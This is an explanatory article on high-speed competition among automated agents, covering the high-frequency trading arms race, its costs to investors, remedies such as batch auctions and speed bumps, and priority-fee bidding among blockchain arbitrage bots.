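# Competition and arms races among autonomous AI agents that contest shared resources at high speed

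## What does it mean for automated agents to compete faster than people can oversee?

An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. Examples include programs that trade on stock exchanges, adjust prices in online shops or route data across a network. An LLM agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a system that is trained on vast amounts of text and can write commands for other software. Older kinds of agents have competed with one another for decades, and LLM agents are now joining them.

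Automated agents compete for shared resources, which are things that several of them want but cannot all have at once, such as bandwidth, computing time, a profitable trade or a fish stock. Latency is the delay between an event and an agent's response to it. When latency is shorter than the time a person needs to notice and react, nobody can intervene during the contest. People can only set the terms beforehand and deal with the results. Such competition sometimes wastes money, jams the resource, sets off a crash or turns into attacks. It can also run for years without trouble, so the main task is to find out which conditions lead to which outcomes.

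### Why rivals both pay for speed

A speed race is a contest in which the first to act takes the prize. Suppose two trading firms chase the same opportunity, worth 10 to whichever acts first. If they are equally fast, each wins half the time and gets 5 on average. A faster connection costs 3, and if only one firm has it, that firm always wins.

| | Firm B stays slow | Firm B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
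| **Firm A stays slow** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **Firm A buys speed** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stays slow, buying lifts A from 5 to 7. If B buys, buying lifts A from 0 to 2. So A buys either way, and B does too for the same reason. They end with 2 each, although both would have had 5 if neither had bought. Neither firm has made a mistake, because the bottom right corner is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

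Between them the firms have spent 6 to divide a prize of 10. Economists call this rent dissipation, in which competitors together spend up to the value of the prize. In this example, buying is worthwhile at any price below 5, and neither firm buys above that. As the price nears 5, the firms' joint spending nears 10, leaving them almost no net gain.

The same problem can recur once both firms have the faster connection. They are level again, and a second upgrade at 3 presents the same choice, because the first 3 is gone whatever they do. Firms that look only one step ahead would buy that too, and together they would then have spent 12 on a prize worth 10. This is a small case of escalation, in which each side answers the other with a stronger or costlier move.

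All of this assumes that the prize stays the same size however quickly someone takes it. If faster trading also makes prices reflect news sooner, other people gain something from the spending, and only part of it is waste.

### Human time and machine time

A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. In many activities, a person needs at least about one second to notice such a cue and physically react. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) compares these times with the trading technology of the day, including a transatlantic cable under construction to save 5 milliseconds and a chip that prepared a trade in 740 nanoseconds, less than a millionth of a second. Working without pause, that chip could prepare about 1.35 million trades in the second a person needs to react.

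LLM agents are far slower. A model typically takes seconds to reach a decision, and minutes when the task has several steps, so a single agent does not react faster than a person. It can still outpace its overseer through the volume of its work, since it can read a long contract in the time a person reads a page, and its operator can run hundreds of copies at once. Oversight can therefore fail either because actions come too quickly to catch or because there are too many to check.

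*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain for their users faster and faster because speed gets each user a better deal. The scenario is based on an analogy with high-frequency trading, and nobody has yet observed such a market.

### Three levels of oversight

A person may have to approve each action before the program takes it, although strictly a program held to this rule is not yet an agent. Under supervision, the program acts on its own within limits while a person watches and can stop it. With no supervision, people learn what the program did from the results.

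The first arrangement fails when an agent acts faster than reviewers can check its actions. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds, so one reviewer can handle two actions a minute. At one action a minute, the reviewer is busy half the time. At ten a minute, the queue grows by eight every minute, and after an hour 480 actions are waiting, which is four hours' work. A reviewer with a queue that long probably starts approving actions without reading them. The operator could hire five reviewers to keep up, but an agent that takes 1,000 actions a second would need 30,000. Even 30,000 reviewers would not help in a speed race, because each action would still wait 30 seconds while a rival took the resource.

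Dropping the approval step is thus another way to gain speed, and the payoff table applies to it too. A firm may value its checks and still give them up because a rival has done so. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to spread autonomous systems generally, since they have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop.

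A supervisor with the power to intervene can still be effective at higher rates of action, but only up to a point. The number of actions that get through before a stop is the rate of action multiplied by the supervisor's reaction time. If the supervisor reacts in one second, almost nothing gets through at one action every ten seconds, but 1,000 actions get through at 1,000 a second. One second is the best case, since it requires the supervisor to be already watching and in no doubt about what is wrong.

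Trading firms therefore put part of the supervision into software. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, describes the usual controls, which sit outside the AI model and act before an order reaches the market. They cap the size of orders, keep prices within an acceptable range and limit a firm's total exposure. In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said of agents in general that relying on a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic.

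### Four kinds of contest

What speed does to a contest depends on what the agents are after.

Some contests reward whoever acts first, for example by buying a share that is briefly underpriced. The dangers in these contests are waste and pressure to abandon checks.

Other contests are over a fixed capacity, the amount of demand that a resource can serve in one period. A network link, for example, is free again a moment after use, so it can't be used up, but it is overloaded when demand exceeds its capacity. Suppose a hundred programs all notice that one route is quiet and switch to it at once. That route jams, the old one empties, and now all hundred notice that the old one is quiet. Slower and more scattered reactions would have spread the load. A price can also help. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way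 in return for a payment from the other, which it can spend on a later request.

In a fishery, the stock regrows, but today's catch reduces future growth. If 1,000 tonnes of fish grow by a tenth each season, boats can take 100 tonnes a season indefinitely. If they take 150, the fish run out in the twelfth season. Each boat has reason to take its share before the others do, which risks depleting the stock. Speed increases that risk when the boats can fish faster than anyone can count what is left.

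Agents also compete over positions that rivals can attack, such as a server, an account, or a military post. An agent in such a contest may gain more by damaging a competitor than by outperforming it. The dangers are attack and escalation, and speed makes both worse because an agent that waits may lose the ability to respond.

Real contests mix these. Programs racing to make a trade can flood their shared network with traffic, and a program that cannot win the race might try to cut a rival's connection.

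### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues had two language models choose how to make way for an emergency vehicle. They had trained one on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

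Two traders who both want the same bargain do not share a goal in this sense, since only one can have it. Their failures count as conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly as any outcome among agents with partly different goals where some alternative would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. By this definition, the outcome in the payoff table where both firms get 2 is a conflict, and so is an emptied fishery. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, such as when sellers work together to keep prices high.

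Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion, however, stem from the agents' incentives, so greater ability may make the outcome worse. It is also not enough for each agent to serve its owner faithfully, because two perfectly loyal agents, one for each firm in the table, would both buy speed.

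The same taxonomy includes seven risk factors, which can feed any of the three failures:

- private information
- network effects, where a small change in who connects to whom alters the behaviour of the whole group
- selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour
- feedback loops among agents that adapt to one another
- difficulty in making believable commitments
- goals or abilities that appear only at the level of the group
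- new openings for attack

### How far AI agents compete in earnest today

When the Cooperative AI Foundation published that taxonomy in February 2025, it acknowledged in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The best evidence since then comes from finance.

Automated trading itself is old and intense. Many firms leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes, according to FMSB, and use AI within them to forecast prices or choose where to send orders. The practitioners FMSB consulted knew of no generative AI in direct trading and described autonomous interaction between AI systems as "not yet a reality" in financial markets. In June 2026, Breeden relied on their review when she said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she added that this could change quickly.

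By autumn 2026, large financial institutions still gave AI agents little autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, published a survey in October in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% had deployed what the survey calls agents for decision support, where a person still decides. Some 46% had systems that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had systems that need approval only for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades or planned to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. Business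 Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in late November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited.

A fairly small group of firms gave these accounts to their regulators, and they may miss activity outside the firms' own systems. The trade press has found more activity there. At least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis cited in Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. An agent that trades for a retail customer through a broker need not appear in a bank's answers about its own systems.

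In shopping, Breeden found that agents mostly recommend and people still pay, though technology firms, merchants and payment systems are working to automate payment too. The agents are also improving. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, refers to recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

### Field data, simulation and theory

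Most of the fast competition that researchers can measure in the field is between fairly simple programs, and much of what they know about competing LLM agents comes from simulation.

Field data can establish that something happens and how often. Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 jumps or falls of more than 0.8% that were over in less than 1.5 seconds, which is more than one per trading day. The prices alone do not reveal the cause, and the researchers acknowledge that telling rival explanations apart may require data on who made each trade.

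Simulation is better at identifying causes, because the experimenter can run the same scene again with one thing changed. In the driving experiment, the special training clearly caused the difference in results. The experiment doesn't show how often real vehicles would fail, and the models it used, versions of GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. In Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to learn which features of their design lead them to herd.

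Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions. The payoff table proves that waste can occur without malice or error, and it gives the exact price at which the waste stops. It does not establish whether a real connection costs 3 or 6, or whether real firms look more than one step ahead. Arguments by analogy need the most checking, because the same mechanism has to work in both settings. A lesson from chips that act in under a microsecond may not apply to assistants that take several seconds to compose an offer.

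## Why do trading firms keep paying for speed?

Researchers have best measured the speed race on stock and futures exchanges, where firms compete to trade at a price that somebody has not yet had time to change. The earlier payoff table showed two firms competing for a prize of 10 but omitted its source. On an exchange, that money comes from the other people who trade there. A fairly simple model shows how it reaches the fast firms and what they do with it.

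### How a quote goes stale

Most exchanges keep an order book for each share, which lists the offers to buy and sell that have not yet been matched. Offers are ranked by best price and, at equal prices, by which came first. A market maker is a firm that keeps both kinds of offer in the book so that others can trade whenever they like. If a share is worth 1,000 pence, the market maker might offer to buy at 998 and sell at 1,002. The gap of 4 pence is the spread. An investor who buys at 1,002 pays 2 pence more than the share is worth, and the market maker earns those 2 pence.

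Now suppose that news makes the share worth 1,006 pence, so the market maker's offer to sell at 1,002 becomes a stale quote. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while other firms send orders to buy at 1,002 and gain 4 pence a share. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so it acts on whichever comes first, even if the gap is a millionth of a second. The market maker can therefore lose money even though it saw the same news at the same moment as the snipers.

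The news that traders race to act on is often just a price change on another venue. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, counted 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same shares in the United States. A large enough change on one of them makes quotes stale on all the rest.

Trading firms pay a great deal to reach the market first. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a private cable between New York and Chicago, finished in 2010, that cost $300 million and cut the round trip by about 3 milliseconds. Firms have since bought microwave links, put their trading programs directly onto chips and rented space on the roofs of exchanges.

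Trading firms also look for ways to save time that cost almost nothing. *Libra* (Mavroudis and Melton, 2019) describes a trader who cut one character from each order message to save time, on a connection that carried ten billion bits a second. Other traders split an order into pieces and sent all but the last piece just before an economic announcement. If the announced figure was good for them, they sent the last piece. If it was bad, they corrupted that piece so that the exchange would discard the order.

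### Who pays for the race

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) provides the standard model. In the model, everyone can see what a share is worth. Investors arrive at random and buy or sell one share each, whatever the spread. News also arrives at random and moves the value up or down. N firms have paid for the same top speed. One of them quotes prices and the other N − 1 wait to snipe.

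When news makes the quote stale, all N firms send a message at once, and chance decides which one the exchange handles first. The quoting firm's cancellation is first with probability 1/N, so even though the firm is as fast as its rivals, it loses the race 80% of the time with five firms and 90% of the time with ten.

To find the spread, call half of it h. Let I be the number of investors who arrive in an hour and K the number of news events, and suppose for simplicity that each event moves the value by the same amount, J. A successful sniper gains J − h. The hourly earnings before the cost of speed are then:

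- for the quoting firm, I × h − K × (J − h) × (N − 1)/N
- for each sniper, K × (J − h) × 1/N

Any firm can switch between quoting and sniping, so neither can pay better than the other for long. Setting the two amounts equal gives

I × h = K × (J − h)

What investors pay through the spread equals everything that sniping is worth, and N has dropped out. (In the original model the jumps differ in size, and the right-hand side is an average over those larger than h.)

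Suppose 100 investors and 50 news events arrive in an hour, each event moves the value by 6 pence, and five firms compete. The table shows what happens at three possible spreads.

| Half-spread | Investors pay per hour | Sniping is worth per hour | Quoting firm earns | Each sniper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 penny | 100 | 250 | −100 | 50 |
| 2 pence | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 pence | 300 | 150 | 180 | 30 |

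At 1 penny, nobody wants to quote. At 3 pence, quoting is so profitable that a sniper would rather quote too, and it undercuts the existing quote. 2 pence is the only level at which no firm wants to change what it is doing.

The model also allows free entry, meaning that any firm may join by paying for speed. If speed costs each firm 40 pence an hour, five firms is exactly the number that can cover the cost. A sixth would cut everyone's share to about 33 pence. The five firms together spend 200 pence an hour on speed, which is the whole value of sniping and also the whole amount that investors pay through the spread. In symbols, with c as the cost of speed to one firm:

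N × c = K × (J − h) = I × h

This is full rent dissipation, and investors fund it. Cheaper technology wouldn't help them. If the cost per firm fell to 20 pence, ten firms would enter and together spend 200 pence again. A faster connection wouldn't help investors either, because all five firms would buy it and be equally fast again, as in the payoff table.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, investors trade just as much when trading costs more, nobody benefits from prices that reflect news a little sooner, and firms can enter freely. If only a handful of firms have the skill to compete, they keep part of the 200 pence as profit, so less is wasted than the model implies, though investors still pay the same.

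### The same prize in less time

Budish and colleagues tested the idea on a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York. Both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a few minutes but hardly move together over a millisecond, because one has to change first. At 1:51:39.590 one afternoon, the futures price had just jumped by about 2.5 index points, and for a moment anyone fast enough could buy the fund at its old price and sell the futures at the new one. The futures price moved first in about 89% of such cases.

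The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the profit on each one stayed about the same, and competition didn't make opportunities rarer. Faster firms took the money sooner, but the amount depended on how far the Chicago price had moved before anyone could update the quote in New York. That fits the model, in which the value of a sniped quote depends on the size of the news and the width of the spread, not on the firms' speed.

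Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year. It involves only one pair of products, which they chose because they knew how to measure it. Calculating the total for all such trades in every market would require identifying each one.

### Counting races in London

A more general count of races has to include the losers. Ordinary market data record only changes to the order book, so they omit both a sniper who comes second and a market maker who cancels too late. The second sniper's order arrives after the quote is gone, and the exchange cancels it. Because the data show only the winner's trade, a researcher can't tell a race from an investor who happened to buy at that moment.

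The exchange does keep the failed messages. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain all of them, about 2.2 billion, from the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to take or cancel a quote for the same share at the same price at nearly the same time. At least one had to be trying to take the quote, and there had to be at least one success and one failure.

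The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the next message by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). At that scale the exchange's own equipment adds some luck, so about 4% of the time the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's.

Races made up about 22% of all trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The figure depends on how close together two messages must be to count as simultaneous, and it rose to 44% with the widest window, 3 milliseconds.

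Six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87% of them, so they were mostly racing one another. They took about 80% of the volume traded in races but had posted only about 42% of it, so much of the money went from slower participants to the fastest six. In the original model only fast firms quote, but Aquilina and colleagues show that slow firms can too. In the worked example, a slow firm would lose every race but still break even, taking in 200 pence an hour from investors and losing 200 to snipers.

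A typical race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. Together, the races cost 0.42 basis points of all trading, where a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. Measured against only the trading that took place outside races, the cost was 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a trade of £10,000. By comparison, the spread cost investors just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper.

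"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that the total prize in these races is about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the definition of a race, and it leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, where firms also race.

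### What newer data add

Several studies from 2026 show how fast the race has become, though they can't count races in the same way. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) covers more than a year of trading in a Nasdaq-100 futures contract in Chicago. The exchange's computer often processed two transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. The traffic after trades looked like a race, but Maciejewski leaves open why the orders came so close together, and the public feed omits the failed attempts that could answer that question.

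*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) also uses a public feed and finds that reactions cluster about 29 microseconds after the previous event. Nearly all of that is the time a message takes to reach the exchange, pass through its computer and come back. The firm's own program takes only a few microseconds to decide. Firms can therefore gain little from making their programs faster, which may explain why they care so much about cables and the position of their machines.

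Another method is to count opportunities instead of races, though this doesn't show whether anyone raced for a given opportunity. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts one each time the midpoint of the spread jumps more than a cent beyond the previous best quote. It uses these counts to test whether fast firms take more quotes and post fewer when opportunities are common, as the theory implies.

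The speed gap between fast firms and everyone else can be much wider than the gap among the fast firms. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) compares the direct data feeds that American exchanges sell with the combined feed that carries prices from all of them. A direct feed delivered a price within tens of microseconds. The combined feed took about 1,128 microseconds in data from 2015 and 2016, though it has since become faster.

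The prize for speed stayed constant in the Chicago data, but it doesn't stay constant in every speed race. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines cryptocurrency arbitrage that takes several linked trades, and measures the time between the first trade and the second. On Binance, a large exchange, most of the volume in one common type of sequence moved from a gap of 70–80 milliseconds to one of 0–10. Profit per sequence fell over the same period, apparently because competition increased, but firms still became faster.

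### What investors gain from fast trading

Computers have also made trading cheaper. Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews the early research and reports that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Fast firms also tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which helps make prices more accurate.

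These findings are compatible with the London ones because they concern different stages in the move to faster trading. Replacing a person on a trading floor with a program saves wages, reduces mistakes, and lets a market maker update thousands of quotes at once. Cutting the program's reaction time from 20 microseconds to 10 brings none of these benefits. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were still competing over milliseconds.

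Speed can also protect the firm that quotes. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) describes Menkveld and Zoican's model of an exchange that becomes faster. A market maker can then replace a stale quote sooner, but fewer ordinary investors' orders arrive in the shorter interval, and those orders had been shielding it from the snipers. The spread widens only if news is frequent compared with investors' orders, so a faster exchange may help investors in a quiet share but cost them money in one with frequent news.

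Adadurov and colleagues measured the protective effect in four cryptocurrency pools, which are programs that quote a price by formula and change it only when somebody trades. On their blockchain, trades go through about every twelve seconds. Updating the quote every second would cut the average price move it is exposed to by 84.5%, but would give snipers twelve times as many chances. In earlier simulations by the same group, one-second intervals raised the number of arbitrage trades between such pools and ordinary exchanges by 535%.

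All of these gains come from replacing old quotes sooner. The firms in the London data were paying to be a few microseconds ahead of one another, which none of these gains requires.

### How a batch auction removes the reason to race

Budish and colleagues propose keeping computerized trading but changing the rule that rewards arriving first. They would use batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and clears them together at one price.

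If the stale offer to sell at 1,002 pence is on a continuous exchange when the share is worth 1,006, the first sniper to reach it buys at 1,002. In a batch auction, several snipers can bid before the interval ends, and none gains by bidding early. A bid of 1,003 loses to a bid of 1,004, and so on until the price reaches 1,006, where the winner makes no profit. The snipers still compete, but their competition now benefits the market maker, who sells at the share's full value.

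The market maker usually won't need this protection, because it has the rest of the interval to cancel. If the fastest firms are 0.1 milliseconds ahead of a slower market maker, their lead matters only when news arrives in the 0.1-millisecond window in which they can still act before the auction and the market maker can't. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, that is about one news event in a thousand.

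In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add two predictions from theory. Firms would no longer have a reason to make their software less robust in order to make it faster, and more orders would wait in the book, which should make sudden small crashes less likely.

Batching delays trading because nobody can trade between auctions, and traders can't act on news that arrives just after one auction until the next. Du and Zhu, whose work Aldridge reviews, calculated that when news comes at unpredictable times, a market should clear far more often than the news arrives so that traders can respond promptly. Fricke and Gerig, however, found that a typical S&P 500 share would trade best with an auction every few seconds, which is less often than Budish and colleagues propose.

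The best field evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which ran batch auctions for years and then stopped. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. Prices became more accurate by some measures but not others, and the market worked better overall. In 2020 the exchange changed to continuous trading. According to Aldridge, shares of small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the change in accuracy for large companies was marginal. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more. This is evidence against slow auctions, especially for shares that few people trade. It is weaker evidence against auctions held every tenth of a second, in which an investor would wait 50 milliseconds on average, compared with two and a half seconds in Taiwan's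 5-second auctions.

European exchanges run frequent auctions too, alongside continuous trading. When the EU's markets regulator reviewed them in 2019, it found that 99.9% of the orders took their price from another market. These auctions can protect the people who use them, but they depend on prices from a continuous market, so nobody can tell from them how well prices would form if every exchange used batches.

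In *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (2022), Kuhle objects that discrete time is an unnecessary restriction. In the paper, the problem begins when an investor splits a large order between two exchanges. A fast firm sees the half that arrives first and reaches the other exchange before the second half does. Kuhle would let investors attach an execution time to each order, so that both halves take effect together. For an investor in Albany, New York, who trades in New York City and Chicago, setting that time 150 milliseconds ahead would make more than 99% of orders execute simultaneously, compared with 4% of ordinary orders. This would protect investors from revealing their own plans, but it wouldn't help a market maker whose quote goes stale on public news, because that race doesn't start with an investor's order.

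An exchange could also sell the right to go first, an approach that *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies on blockchains.

### What speed bumps have done

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. IEX, an American stock exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. Since the delay is the same for everyone, the fastest firm still arrives first. The delay helps orders whose prices the exchange adjusts, because its computer can update them while a sniper's order is waiting. It doesn't help ordinary quotes, which market makers have to cancel by sending their own messages.

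Some designs delay only the orders that take a quote and let cancellations through at once. In the worked example, the market maker would then nearly always cancel in time, and could charge investors less. But an investor who tries to take a quote may find that the market maker has already cancelled it.

The clearest field result comes from currency trading, where Mavroudis and Melton tested Libra on a live market used by about 900 firms in 50 countries. Libra is a matching rule meant to stop tiny, often accidental differences in delay from deciding who trades. They report less sniping and only a small effect on the firms' existing strategies, even when they set the delay higher than necessary. Melton worked for Refinitiv, which runs currency markets of this kind, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Still, the result suggests that an exchange can reduce the race for speed without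 driving its customers away.

### Why exchanges leave the rule alone

Exchanges sell speed by renting out space next to their own computers and charging for the fastest data feeds. In the worked example, the firms spend 200 pence an hour on speed, and the exchange receives whatever part of that goes on rent and data. Batch auctions would make both products worth much less. Adadurov and colleagues cite later work by Budish and others that gives this as the reason established exchanges haven't adopted such auctions.

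A new exchange has no such income to protect and could try to win investors with narrower spreads, but it would have to draw them away from the exchanges where everyone already trades. If that worked, the older exchanges could copy the rule, and the new exchange would lose the advantage it had paid to establish.

Pressure from customers is also weak. Aquilina and colleagues think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about, though large investors would notice a saving of 17%. The few firms that win most races have much more at stake. Regulators could impose a change, and several have had to rule on particular speed bumps, but as of 2021 they had not broadly agreed on whether to act.

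## What happens when blockchain bots bid for priority instead of racing for it?

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that its operators extend one batch, or block, at a time. Someone has to decide which waiting transactions go into the next block and in what order. Stock exchanges mostly decide by time of arrival, but blockchains have tried several other rules in less than a decade. Blockchain records are public and often include failed attempts, whereas in London only a regulator could obtain records of those. Each rule change is therefore a rough natural experiment, although prices, traders and technology were changing too.

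### Why a place in the block is worth money

A block can hold only a limited amount of computation, which is measured in units called gas. Users pay for block space by the unit of gas and can usually add a priority fee for an earlier place. Transactions are pending until they are added to a block. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs programs, anyone could traditionally read pending transactions.

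Some of those programs are exchanges. If two of them price a token differently, a bot can buy on one and sell on the other in a single transaction, which cancels if either half fails. Only the first bot to do this profits. Researchers call the profit available from controlling the order of transactions "maximal extractable value", or MEV.

### Eighty-five bids in fourteen seconds

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded bots' pending transactions on Ethereum for nine months. At the time, a new block appeared about every 15 seconds, at an unpredictable moment. The miner who assembled it earned most by putting the transactions with the highest fees first. Bots therefore competed in priority fee auctions, in which a bot that saw a rival's transaction could replace its own with a copy that offered a higher fee. The most common software forwarded a replacement only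 if it raised the bot's own last bid by at least 12.5%, but the new bid could beat the rival's by any amount.

On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. Filling the order was worth 0.79 ether, or about $267. Two bots competed to fill it, one placing 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 in 12.1 seconds. Their bids started at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. The block included the bids they had reached after five to six seconds, when 134.02 gwei beat 133.76, and the winner paid about $5.

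The losing bot also paid a fee, about $1.50, for the computation it had used. Its transaction went into the same block but stopped because the order had already been filled. By then it had used 33,547 units of gas, compared with the winner's 113,265.

Both bots kept raising their bids, which reached 8,856 gwei too late to count. With the amount of gas the winner used, that last bid would have cost about one ether, more than the trade was worth.

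### Why a bot may bid more than the prize

Suppose two bots, A and B, want a prize worth 100. The winner pays its bid, and the loser pays 30% of its own last bid, roughly the proportion in the 2018 contest. Each raise must be at least 12.5%. A has bid 80 and B has just bid 90. On its turn, each bot compares stopping now with making one more bid and winning.

| Bot to move | Its last bid | Result if it stops | Its next bid | Result if that bid wins |
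|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −24 | 95 | +5 |
| B | 90 | −27 | 107 | −7 |
| A | 95 | −28.5 | 110 | −10 |
| B | 107 | −32.1 | 122 | −22 |
| A | 110 | −33 | 124 | −24 |
| B | 122 | −36.6 | 138 | −38 |

B bids more than 100 on its first move in the table because winning at that price would lose it 7, while stopping would lose it 27. It quits only when another raise would cost more than stopping. A then pays 124 for a prize of 100, and B pays 36.6 and wins nothing.

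These bots look only one move ahead. A bot with more foresight would raise its bid slowly and hope that the block arrives while bids are still low. Daian and colleagues found that bots moved toward this strategy, with their typical raise settling over time at or just above the 12.5% minimum. In a model of this behavior, two bots take turns making the smallest allowed raise, and if one breaks the pattern, the other immediately bids the whole profit. The bots don't have to communicate to do this, and the miner receives less.

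Across 138,948 arbitrage trades, most of them uncontested, the median winning bot kept 65% of the revenue. In contested trades, winners still kept more than half of the revenue on average, though many made close to nothing. These figures leave out the cost of failed transactions and servers, so they somewhat overstate profits.

Speed still mattered when bots bid for priority. Their reaction times fell substantially over the period, and the number of raises per contest grew. A bot with a slow connection could sometimes do better by raising its bid on a fixed schedule than by waiting to see its rival's bid.

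### Sealed bids

Bots bid repeatedly because they could see one another's offers and didn't know when the block would close. Daian and colleagues reasoned that with hidden bids and a known closing time, each bot would bid once, close to the full value of the prize, and nearly all the profit would go to whoever ran the auction.

Ethereum moved partway towards this. An organisation called Flashbots introduced sealed bids, which bots send through a private channel. Specialist firms called builders now run auctions and assemble the blocks. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that builders filter out most losing bids before they reach the chain. Losing bots therefore take up little block space, and much of the money goes to validators, who have replaced the miners. The bots still compete, but most of what the losers do no longer appears in the public record.

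### When the first to arrive wins

Some blockchains process transactions in order of arrival, as a stock exchange does, so bots there went back to competing on speed, though in a cruder way. In *Playing the MEV Game on a First-Come-First-Served Blockchain* (2024), Carillo and Hu identified more than 188,000 arbitrage trades on Terra Classic, which had fixed fees. Successful bots sent several transactions that failed for each one that worked, and they benefited from having a computer in the right part of the network.

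*A Study of MEV Extraction Techniques on a First-Come-First-Served Blockchain* (Öz, Rezabek and colleagues, 2023) found widespread arbitrage on Algorand too. It points out that where transaction fees are low, a bot can also clog the network to influence the order in which transactions are processed. It found no sign in the public record that particular bots had optimised their connections to particular block producers.

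Bots send copies because of the way messages travel. A shorter cable reliably gets a message to a stock exchange sooner. A transaction on a public network passes through relays that add random delays, so each extra copy is another ticket in a lottery. In *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, Capponi and Zhu calculate how many tickets the bots buy. With N equally placed bots, a prize V and a fee C for each copy, the total in equilibrium is

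copies = (N − 1)/N × V/C

If five bots compete for $10 and each copy costs 10 cents, they send 80 copies in total, spending $8 and keeping $2. If the fee falls to 1 cent, they send 800 copies and still spend $8. The lower fee saves the competitors nothing, just as cheaper speed saves traders nothing on a stock exchange, but here the network must also process ten times as many messages.

### Cheap block space fills with failed transactions

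The largest floods of bot transactions have come on rollups, which are faster, cheaper blockchains that process transactions themselves and record the results on Ethereum. One operator, the sequencer, usually decides the order of transactions. Blocks come so quickly that a bot often has no time to find an opportunity before sending a transaction, so it sends transactions that search for one as they run. Wang and colleagues report that these probes used more than half of all gas on two large rollups, Base and Optimism, in early 2025. The probes paid less than a quarter of the fees, and 6–12% of them led to a trade.

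To explain the volume, Wang and colleagues start with a model in which transactions run in random order. This simplifies fast chains, where a bot may get an early place without paying for it. A probe collects any opportunities that appeared before its turn and that nobody else has taken. Bots keep sending probes until the average probe earns only enough to cover its fee. When blocks have spare room and there is no minimum fee, bots send a very large number of probes before reaching that point.

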